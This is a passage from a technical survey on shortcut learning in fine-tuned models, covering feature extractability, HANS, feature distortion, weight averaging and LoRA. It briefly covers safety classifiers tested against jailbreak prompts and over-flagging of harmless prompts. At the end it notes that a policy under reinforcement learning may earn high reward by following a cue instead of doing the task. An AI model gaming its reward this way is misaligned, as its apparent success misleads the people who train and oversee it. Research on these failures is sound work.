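| 201 to 400 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 400 | 0.02 | 12 | 0.30 | 180 |
| Total | | | 142 | | 535 |

Both probes might reach 99% accuracy after training on all 1,000 sentences, but the target feature takes nearly four times as many bits because its probe needs more examples to reach that accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, the real part-of-speech tags took 173,000 bits and the random tags took 302,000, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags.

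A feature's extractability is how easily it can be decoded from a particular pretrained model, and a shorter description length means higher extractability. Extractability depends on what the model learned in pretraining, unlike the number of linear pieces, or the pixel footprint that Hermann and colleagues used to vary availability. For the same sentences, subject-verb agreement may be nearly as easy to decode as a single word in one model and impossible to decode in another.

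Test items that also appear in the training data can inflate a probe's accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets used to probe language models and found many such items. In the semantic role dataset, a program could answer 32% of the test items by looking up the label it had seen before. Removing those items lowered the accuracy of a probe on BERT by about 5%, but by about 15% on a copy of BERT with random weights, so pretraining seems to give BERT information about semantic roles. They also argue that description length is not inherently a better measure than accuracy, because accuracy separates pretrained models from random ones once the repeated items are gone.

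### Extractability against evidence

Lovering and colleagues proposed that the feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how extractable the target feature is compared with the shortcut, and on how many counter-examples the training data contain. They divided all possible examples into four groups.

| | Shortcut present | Shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | Both (label 1) | Target only (label 1) |
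| **Target absent** | Shortcut only (label 0) | Neither (label 0) |

Training sets began with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, so either feature predicted every label. The researchers then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples with "shortcut only" ones. The shortcut fails only on these counter-examples, so its predictivity is 1 minus the counter-example rate. A model that still relies on the shortcut after training will make errors on new "shortcut only" examples.

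The first tests used lists of ten numbers and a small recurrent network without pretraining. The shortcut was always whether the list contained the number 2. The ratio in the last column is the shortcut's description length divided by the target's, so a higher ratio means the target is easier to extract relative to the shortcut.

| Target feature | Target, thousands of bits | Shortcut, thousands of bits | Ratio |
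|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.0024 |
| Some two neighbours are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.0015 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.0009 |

When the target was the number 1, the network made no errors at a counter-example rate of 0.1% (200 of 200,000 examples). It kept making errors even with a large share of counter-examples when the target was a match between the first and last numbers. The description lengths are rough, and are better read as a ranking of the targets by difficulty. Sending 200,000 labels with no model takes 200,000 bits, and two of the targets took more than that because the network overfitted the small early blocks.

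For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of English sentences, in which the label was whether a sentence was grammatical. The target features came from three areas of grammar:

- **Subject-verb agreement** (seven datasets). "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is correct, while the same sentence with "wounds" is not. In both, the noun just before the verb is singular, which was one of the shortcuts.
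- **Negative polarity items** (four datasets), words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is correct. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, although it also contains a negation.
- **Filler-gap dependencies** (nine datasets), where a verb can lack its object only in certain constructions. "I know what you recognized" is correct and "I know that you recognized" is not.

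Other shortcuts included sentence length, verb tense and the presence of particular words. Each training set had 2,000 sentences. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a recurrent network that used GloVe, an older set of pretrained word vectors. For each dataset, they recorded the lowest counter-example rate at which a model solved the task almost perfectly, with an F-score above 0.99.

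The table gives the rank correlation between that rate and the ratio of description lengths. A negative value means a model needed fewer counter-examples when the target was relatively easier to extract.

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

In most cases, the ratio of the two features' description lengths predicted behaviour better than either length alone. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models often used the target even if the training data contained no counter-examples to the shortcut.

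This roughly matches the prediction from Marty and colleagues' compression formula. With 2,000 training examples of this kind, relying on the shortcut requires about 20 extra bits at a counter-example rate of 0.1%, 140 at 1% and 750 at 10%. A target that is harder to describe therefore needs more counter-examples before it is worth using.

GPT-2's correlation was much weaker than BERT's. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing shortcut, so its result partly reflects which features it could learn at all. T5 generally needed more counter-examples than the other transformers, perhaps because the researchers used a new output layer instead of the text output it was pretrained with. The correlations also rest on only 20 datasets, many of which test the same rule of grammar.

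The design's training sets also differ from MNLI in an important way, because they contain no "target only" examples. Nearly all the entailed pairs in MNLI are of this kind, since fewer than 2% have complete word overlap. A model that used only complete overlap would do badly on MNLI, so BERT probably learned something more gradual, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common. A later experiment extended the design to reinforcement learning.

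### Whether the explanation is circular

Lovering and colleagues measured how extractable each feature was separately, before the training run in which the two features competed. If the only evidence that a shortcut was more extractable were that the model used it, extractability couldn't explain why the model used it. Measured separately, extractability could fail to predict which feature the model would use, and for GPT-2 it often did.

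But measuring first does not make the two quantities fully independent. Voita and Titov kept the language model fixed and trained only a probe, while Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change during the measurement. Their description length therefore measures how quickly a model learns a feature in fine-tuning, and they use it to predict what the model learns in fine-tuning. The two quantities are even more closely related in the grammar datasets. The researchers could not easily write "target only" sentences, so they measured the target feature by training the model to tell "both" from "shortcut only", which is the distinction a model has to learn to stop relying on the shortcut. On the number lists, where they could try both methods, the two gave the same order of difficulty.

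The result is still informative, because a feature that a model learns quickly on its own might have lost to a shortcut, for example if the shortcut left too little gradient for the model to learn it. The correlations suggest that how quickly a model learns a feature in isolation is a fair guide to whether it will use that feature when a shortcut is also available, as Marty and colleagues found with digits. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not show that extractability causes the choice. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as grammatical analysis, to make the target feature more extractable and then checking whether the model's preference changes.

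### More pretraining, fewer counter-examples

Changing the amount of pretraining comes close to such a test. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They compared these twelve models with the public RoBERTa model, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

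Each model was fine-tuned on 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, the label was 1 if the main verb ended in "ing", but every training sentence labeled 1 also contained the word "the", and no other training sentence did. The test sentences came from different templates and separated the two features. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature.

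Before drawing conclusions about which features models preferred, Warstadt and colleagues checked that each model could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Models could learn most of the features, even after pretraining on 1 million words. But models pretrained on less than 100 million words were poor at learning whether a sentence contained an adjective and whether it used a certain grammatical construction. The researchers excluded runs that failed these checks.

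They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the linguistic feature gave the right label and the surface feature gave the wrong one. They call this inoculation. Only half of these sentences are counter-examples in the sense used for HANS, because the other half have the linguistic feature without the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining | Preference with no inoculation | Inoculation at which the linguistic feature overtakes |
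|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not complete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often linguistic | Already under way at 0% |

A model needs far less pretraining text to represent a linguistic feature than to use it in preference to a surface feature. In one task, the label depended on whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", and the surface feature was whether each word began with a capital letter. The public RoBERTa model relied on the verb when 10 of the 10,000 fine-tuning sentences were disambiguating. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences.

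Differences in extractability could explain this gap. A model can pass the check on a single feature even if it learns the feature slowly, and further pretraining may make that feature easier to learn. This is a conjecture, since Warstadt and colleagues did not measure description lengths. The comparison with the public model is also harder to interpret than the others, because that model was pretrained on additional kinds of text, including news, as well as on more words.

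The preference depended strongly on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length and chose the linguistic feature even with no inoculation. They strongly favoured capitalisation, and to a lesser extent particular words and word order. A person would not have predicted this from how simple the rules look, since "longer than a certain number of words" looks about as simple as "contains the word *the*".

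BERT can also prefer a grammatical rule when the training data do not require it. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned a large version of BERT to judge questions such as "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" The training data fitted both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the last auxiliary verb in the sentence. In all 20 training runs, BERT learned the main-clause rule, with more than 99% of test pairs correct. It also learned the grammatical rule for reflexive pronouns and verb tense, but followed linear order for negative polarity items.

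BERT's failure on HANS can be reconciled with these results because the tasks require different knowledge. Finding the main clause takes one piece of grammatical knowledge, while entailment also depends on word meanings and knowledge of the world. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that a model needs more pretraining to represent and prefer a high-level feature like entailment. MNLI also contains very few counter-examples to the rival feature.

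### Results from 2025 and 2026

The original HANS result still holds for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a newly fine-tuned BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the HANS non-entailment pairs that test reliance on lexical overlap.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used Llama-2-7B, a much larger model from 2023. They fine-tuned one copy to write new MNLI-style pairs and then trained a classifier on those pairs, expecting the generated data to strengthen the overlap shortcut. The correlation was hardly stronger in the generated data, where about 92% of fully overlapping pairs had the entailment label, compared with 90% in MNLI. Accuracy on HANS did not fall consistently, although the generated data usually gave worse results than the same amount of real data. The researchers then selected generated pairs so that every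 entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. With no counter-examples left, accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs fell towards zero, so more pretraining had not made this model immune to a shortcut that always worked in its fine-tuning data.

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, July 2026) tested two small recent models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B Instruct, the second of which had already been tuned to follow instructions. Singh divided MNLI pairs into high and low overlap at the median and selected training data in which overlap gave the right label 99% of the time. After training on this data, Llama scored 95.8% on test pairs where overlap gave the right label and 81.1% on a balanced set, while Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. The balanced set also includes pairs where overlap gives the right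 label, so accuracy on the pairs where it misleads must have been lower still. Both models still scored far above chance on the balanced set, so they were using more than overlap.

Singh also added artificial shortcuts to film reviews. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" indicated the label. When 99% of the training data contained the shortcut, Gemma's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 60.2% after training on capitals and 84.2% after training on prefixes. Linear probes could easily decode the prefix, so Singh concludes that how easily a shortcut can be decoded does not alone determine how much harm it does. In Singh's account, a shortcut does more harm when the model encodes it in a direction close to the one that encodes the label.

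The comparison may have a simpler explanation, because the standard version of this review dataset is already in lower case. If the experiments used that dataset, an unaltered review would carry the signal for "positive" in the first version of the experiment but no signal in the second, where the model could rely on the words of the review instead. Singh also ran each experiment only once. The result is a reason for caution about extractability, but not strong evidence against it.

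These fine-tuning results come from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they don't show how a frontier model would do on HANS after training on MNLI. Tests without fine-tuning give some indication of how larger models behave. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested prompted models, including GPT-5.2, on Japanese particles with meanings such as "only" or "even". Smaller models often failed when the premise looked similar to a hypothesis that it did not entail, while larger models and one well-trained model with 8 billion parameters generally answered correctly. Although GPT-5.2 avoided this overlap shortcut, it still did badly on problems that depended on a presupposition.

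*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, tended to do better at inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared more of their wording. This is only a correlation, and sentence length may explain part of it. The paper measured similarity by counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. Longer sentences tend to need more edits, and the models also did worse on them.

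Examples in a prompt can be ambiguous in the same way as fine-tuning data. If a prompt shows ten labelled pairs and word overlap matches the label in all of them, the model can label the next pair by overlap or by meaning. Reading the prompt changes no weights, so starved gradients and growing margins cannot affect which one it uses. Any preference must come from earlier training or from the model's design, and whatever the model picks up from the examples is lost when the prompt is removed. A user can add a counter-example and see at once whether the answers change. Description length does not apply directly here, because it measures how quickly a model learns a feature when its weights, or those of a probe, are trained. Fine-tuning can also alter the pretrained features themselves (feature distortion), which examples in a prompt cannot do.

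## How fine-tuning alters what pretraining learned

A fine-tuned model can fail on new data because it relies on an easy feature even though its representations also contain a better one. It can also fail because fine-tuning has damaged the better feature, so that it no longer works on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. This damage, called feature distortion, can occur even when the data contain no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traced it to the new output layer that developers usually add to a pretrained network.

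### Distortion in a two-layer network

Kumar and colleagues analysed a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions. The first layer is a matrix *B* that turns an input *x* into a shorter list of features *Bx*. The output layer *v* takes a weighted sum of those features, so the prediction is

*f*(*x*) = *v* · *Bx*.

Pretraining supplies *B*, while *v* starts from random values or from zero. Linear probing trains *v* and leaves *B* alone. Full fine-tuning trains both at once. With squared error and step size *η*, an example with label *y* changes the first layer by

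change in *B* = 2*η* (*y* − *f*(*x*)) *v* *x*ᵀ.

The change is proportional to the error, which is usually large when the output layer is random. It affects only directions that occur in the fine-tuning inputs. If a direction *u* is at right angles to every fine-tuning input *x*, then *x*ᵀ*u* is zero and *Bu* never changes. When a new input has a component along *u*, that component still produces its old features, but the output layer has adapted to the altered ones.

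In an invented example with two input values, the correct answer is always *x*₁ + *x*₂. The pretrained model has one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, with both weights equal to 1, so the ideal output weight *v* is also 1. But the fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0) with the label 1, so *x*₂ is always zero.

1. The prediction is *vb*₁, so the error is 1 − *vb*₁.
2. Each step changes *v* in proportion to the error times *b*₁, and *b*₁ in proportion to the error times *v*. It leaves *b*₂ at 1 because *x*₂ is zero.
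3. When the steps are very small, these two rates keep *b*₁² − *v*² constant.
4. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 1.

If *v* starts at 0, then *b*₁² − *v*² = 1 throughout. Together with *vb*₁ = 1, this gives *b*₁ = 1.27 and *v* = 0.79. For the new input (0, 1) the network predicts *vb*₂ = 0.79, although the right answer is 1.

| Starting *v* | Final *b*₁ | Final *v* | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
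|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

A linear probe would reach *v* = 1 from any starting value and be correct on every input. Stopping full fine-tuning early would not help. The network is correct on every input only when *v* and *b*₁ are both 1, which requires *b*₁² − *v*² to be 0, but this quantity stays at 1 in the first row and −3 in the last.

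Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with more input dimensions than the training data cover. If the pretrained features are good enough, the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning stays above a positive bound at every point in training. The bound rises with the mismatch between the starting output layer *v*₀ and the ideal one *v*\*, which they measure by

*φ*² = |(*v*₀ · *v*\*)² − (*v*\* · *v*\*)²|.

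Out of distribution, linear probing's error becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's as the pretrained features approach perfection. In distribution, full fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can adapt them to the task.

### Ten tests on images

Kumar and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained image networks on six datasets and tested them on ten others with shifted distributions. They also tried a two-stage procedure, which trains the output layer alone and then the whole network. This corresponds to the middle row of the example, where the output layer already fits, so fitting the data does not require changing the features. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in per cent.

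| Fine-tuning data | New data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Output layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of the same classes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | New subtypes of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | Pictures in other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
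| FMoW satellite images | Another continent | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, such as paintings and sculptures | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that fool a ResNet-50 | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images from the fine-tuning sources, compared with 82.9% for the linear probe and 85.7% for the two-stage procedure, which trains the output layer first. Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the linear probe in-distribution but about 7 points worse out-of-distribution. The two-stage procedure beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution.

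Full fine-tuning beat the probe only on the two close replicas, where the theory predicts little harm. The quality of the pretrained features also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 71% on the new subtypes and the probe only 66%. With early stopping, full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% to the probe's 67.1%, even when they used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

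Distortion usually removes only part of the benefit of pretraining. The conference slides of Kumar and colleagues illustrate the Living-17 dataset with bears. The fine-tuning data include black bears and sloth bears, while the new data include brown bears and polar bears. A network trained from scratch scored 58.2% on the new data. Pretraining raised that score by 24 points when followed by a linear probe and by about 20 points when followed by full fine-tuning.

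On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts but is only about 13%, whereas in the linear model the features in unseen directions do not move at all. Training the output layer first had a much larger effect, reducing the movement to 0.0011 and 0.0009. This is stronger support for the theory's other claim, that a poor starting output layer causes most of the change.

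### Whether a good output layer is enough

The error left at the start of full training limits how far the features can move. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) calls this the "energy" available for adapting them, and finds that the initial training accuracy and loss determine it. The scale of the weights also affects how far the features move. In the invented example, starting values of 0 and 2 produce errors of the same size, but *b*₁ moves by 0.27 with the first and 0.45 with the second. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the relative scale of the starting weights in different layers affects whether a network keeps learning features during fine-tuning.

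If a task requires features that the pretrained network lacks, even the best output layer leaves a large error, and fine-tuning the whole network afterward can still distort the pretrained features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that training the output layer first only delays this distortion. In its experiments, the eventual distortion was comparable to that of full fine-tuning and large enough to lower test performance. The paper studies an alternative that gives the inner layers a smaller learning rate than the outer ones throughout training, so that the output layer can adapt as the features gradually change.

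This is compatible with the small movements on Living-17. The network in that experiment was pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, including various kinds of bear. A linear probe already classified 96.5% of the in-distribution images correctly, so fine-tuning had little left to correct.

### Distortion and an easy feature together

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) tested the same three procedures on data with a deliberate shortcut. They paired each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a handwritten digit from MNIST, so that a bird, for example, usually appeared with a 2. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Shah and colleagues had trained on similar pictures from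 random weights.

The hardest test used photographs from STL and randomly chosen digits, so the digit matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy on this test.

| Procedure | 95% agreement | 99% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Output layer first | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

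When the digits on the STL photographs matched the labels, full fine-tuning scored between 97.9% and 99.3%, the highest of the four methods at every level of agreement. The network had learned to depend heavily on the digit. Pretraining nonetheless made it far more accurate than a network trained from scratch.

A low score on this test could come from distorted photograph features or from reliance on the digit. When Trivedi and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same pretrained network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it scored 85.5% on STL. Most of the fall to 36.3% or 27.0% therefore probably comes from reliance on the digit rather than from distorted features.

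A linear probe can use only the features that pretraining has already made easy to extract, and a network pretrained on photographs represents objects well. Full fine-tuning can also build better digit features. Once those fit nearly every training image, little gradient remains to preserve or improve the photograph features. Training the output layer before full fine-tuning helped most when the digit and photograph agreed in 95% of training images, because learning from the photograph still reduced the loss on the exceptions. At 99% and 100% agreement, the full fine-tuning that followed slightly increased reliance on the digit.

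Trivedi and colleagues also point out that if the first stage fits the output layer to the data using an easy feature, the second stage may send no useful gradient towards the harder one. To prevent this, they tried three changes to the first stage. Two trained the output layer on perturbed representations, chosen either to change its predictions or to make them uncertain, and the third averaged several sparse output layers. With digits present, these changes raised accuracy on the random pairings by at least 2 points over the ordinary two-stage procedure. On natural images, the gains ranged from about 2 points on shifted CIFAR-10 data to almost none on Living-17.

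For natural images too, the best procedure depends on the task. In the table, similarity compares the representations before and after training, and 1 means no change. For DomainNet, the fine-tuning data are sketches, and the new data are clip art, paintings and photographs. The CIFAR-10 column for new data averages the results on CIFAR-10.1 and STL.

| Fine-tuning data | Procedure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Similarity |
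|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Linear probe | 89.1% | 80.1% | 1.00 |
| DomainNet sketches | Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 45.2% | 0.61 |
| DomainNet sketches | Output layer first | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probe | 91.4% | 81.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 95.4% | 87.5% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output layer first | 94.4% | 86.8% | 0.79 |

On DomainNet, full fine-tuning scored 45% on images in new styles, while the linear probe scored 80%. The change in style cannot explain the whole gap, because full fine-tuning also scored 13 points lower than the linear probe on new sketches, the style used in training, despite high training accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the network learned shortcuts. It could also have overfitted to a small training set. Kumar and colleagues gave the set's size, about 20,000 images, as a possible reason for their own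 poor in-distribution result on DomainNet.

On CIFAR-10, the features changed a lot and accuracy improved. Its images are 32 pixels wide, much coarser than the photographs used in pretraining, so some change was probably necessary. Chang and colleagues tracked a CLIP model as it trained on CIFAR-10 and found that its sensitivity to medium-scale detail first fell and then rose. They interpret the fall as correcting a mismatch with the pretraining data and the rise as the start of overfitting.

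The advantage of full fine-tuning over a linear probe on CIFAR-10 varies between studies. On STL, Trivedi and colleagues found full fine-tuning 3.5 points better, whereas Kumar and colleagues found it 2.7 points worse. Training details may therefore determine which method does better when the shift is moderate. The two-stage procedure also requires careful settings, as Trivedi and colleagues had to use very small learning rates in the second stage and freeze some of the network's normalisation parameters to get acceptable results on DomainNet and Living-17.

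### Averaging the weights before and after

Some pretrained models can do a task without any fine-tuning. CLIP, for instance, classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned such models and then averaged the old and new weights. If *θ*₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and *θ*₁ for the weights afterwards, the combined model uses

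*θ* = (1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*₁.

With *α* = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its two values. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. The shifted test sets below are the four ImageNet variants that Kumar and colleagues used, plus ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
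| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Output layer fine-tuned, then averaged | 83.7% | 79.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged | 86.8% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaging after full fine-tuning recovered all the lost robustness and slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet itself. Full fine-tuning lost almost 5 points on the shifted sets even though it started from CLIP's own caption-based output layer rather than a random one, so a sensible starting output layer does not always prevent the loss.

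It is easiest to see why averaging works when fine-tuning changes only the output layer. Averaging the weights then averages the two models' raw scores, so the more confident model has more influence. Suppose that, for a sketch of a lemon, the original model scores "lemon" 4 units above "tennis ball" and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 unit above "lemon". The average favours "lemon" by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 units. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each had more influence where it was usually better.

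This argument does not carry over directly to networks in which every layer has changed. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights normally gives accuracy no better than chance. But a fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Researchers do not yet know why the models on that line are often more robust than either endpoint.

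Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A developer with only in-distribution test data could not have detected that difference. In many of the experiments, all of which were on image classification, setting *α* to 0.5 worked nearly as well as the best value. The method also depends on the pretrained model having useful features. If that model already relies on a shortcut, averaging offers no obvious way to remove it.

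### Full and low-rank fine-tuning of language models

Developers often adapt language models without changing all the weights directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*(new) = *W* + *s* *PQ*.

If *W* has 1,024 rows and columns and the rank is 16, then *P* and *Q* together contain 32,768 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 in *W*. The constant *s* sets the scale of the update. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. LoRA therefore does not necessarily distort features less than full fine-tuning, even though it adjusts far fewer numbers.

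*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models that label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. The models were an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right and can generate text. Both have about 400 million weights and were pretrained on the same data. The fine-tuning data were 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The new data were artificial prompts, many written to evade safeguards (WildJailbreak), real user prompts (ToxicChat) and harmless prompts that look harmful (OR-Bench). Each table cell gives LoRA first and full fine-tuning second. The first three columns of results show accuracy averaged over the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

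| Model and output | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, new output layer | 82.6%, 84.6% | 63.8%, 69.6% | 79.1%, 82.4% | 37.9%, 27.1% |
| Decoder, new output layer | 78.0%, 80.8% | 54.5%, 56.5% | 75.4%, 77.1% | 61.7%, 53.3% |
| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7%, 81.3% | 55.7%, 57.7% | 76.8%, 77.8% | 66.0%, 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7%, 82.6% | 69.0%, 68.7% | 84.5%, 86.3% | 29.1%, 34.2% |

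Full fine-tuning did not lose more accuracy than LoRA on new data here. It did better on every measure in the first three rows, and the results in the last row were mixed. But the table's figures come from the original learning rates, and LoRA's was too high. When Alderete and colleagues chose both rates for the encoder by the same search, LoRA scored 84.4% on Aegis and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The high rate may also explain some of LoRA's deficit on new data.

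The decoder's required output mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy on WildJailbreak by 13 points for LoRA and 11 for full fine-tuning. The reason cannot influence a verdict the model has already written, so the benefit must come from training. A sentence of the same length with no real content did not improve LoRA's in-distribution accuracy.

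A decoder that generates its verdict as text uses its pretrained output layer, but replacing a random output layer with this one raised accuracy on WildJailbreak and ToxicChat by only about 1 or 2 points. This suggests that a pretrained output layer helps little unless it already produces good answers. The result does not refute Kumar and colleagues' distortion theory, because the pretrained decoder was no better than chance at the task and so still had a large error to correct.

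Alderete and colleagues prompted a much larger model, with 8 billion weights, without fine-tuning it. It scored 77.7% on WildJailbreak when it wrote a verdict and flagged only 2.6% of the harmless prompts. This comparison doesn't measure how much robustness fine-tuning removed, because the models differ in size and training. The small models' tendency to flag harmless prompts may partly reflect a shortcut based on alarming words, similar to the shortcut based on identity words in CivilComments. Alderete and colleagues suggest that the tendency may also arise because repeated examples made unsafe prompts more common in the training data.

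### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the new one. *VeFA* (2025) calls this loss of pretrained knowledge "forgetting". It differs from out-of-distribution loss, which is lower accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself when the inputs change. The CLIP model that did worse on ImageNet-A after fine-tuning showed out-of-distribution loss. Detecting forgetting would require testing the model on an unrelated task, such as reading printed words.

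Fine-tuning can erase knowledge from pretraining without making a model generalise much worse to new tasks. *Mellow* (2025) describes a small language model that answers questions about sound recordings. After LoRA training, the model could still answer a question about who the president of the United States was, but after full fine-tuning it could not. The two versions generalised about equally well to new audio tasks, and full fine-tuning gave better results on most of the audio tasks the model was trained for. A developer who needs only the audio tasks would gain little from the knowledge that LoRA preserved.

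LoRA does not rule out forgetting either. Shuttleworth and co-authors, cited by Alderete and colleagues, found that LoRA on RoBERTa nearly matched full fine-tuning's accuracy but added strong new directions to the weight matrices, almost at right angles to the pretrained ones. They showed that these directions cause forgetting. *VeFA* proposes to avoid such drift by keeping each adapted layer's outputs within the space that the pretrained layer could already produce.

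*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that LoRA made some larger language models easier to fool with altered inputs and others harder, depending on the dataset. The paper argues that forgetting probably contributes little to these changes, because LoRA freezes the original weights and the new matrices contain no earlier knowledge to lose. But the model computes with *W* + *s* *PQ*, the sum of the frozen weights and the scaled product of the new matrices, so the new matrices can still disrupt what the frozen weights do. Removing them restores the original model exactly, whereas a developer can undo full fine-tuning only by keeping a copy of the old weights.

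## Preference training and reinforcement learning

In most of the fine-tuning experiments so far, every input came with a correct label. Developers also train language models on judgements of their own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes an answer and receives a number, the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a second network, the reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Either network can learn a shortcut. The reward model may score answers by a cue that happened to go with people's choices, and the policy may get high rewards by following a cue in the prompt.

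### What the feedback leaves open

Reward models usually rest on the assumption that people choose between two answers, A and B, according to the formula

probability of preferring A = 1/(1 + e^(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))),

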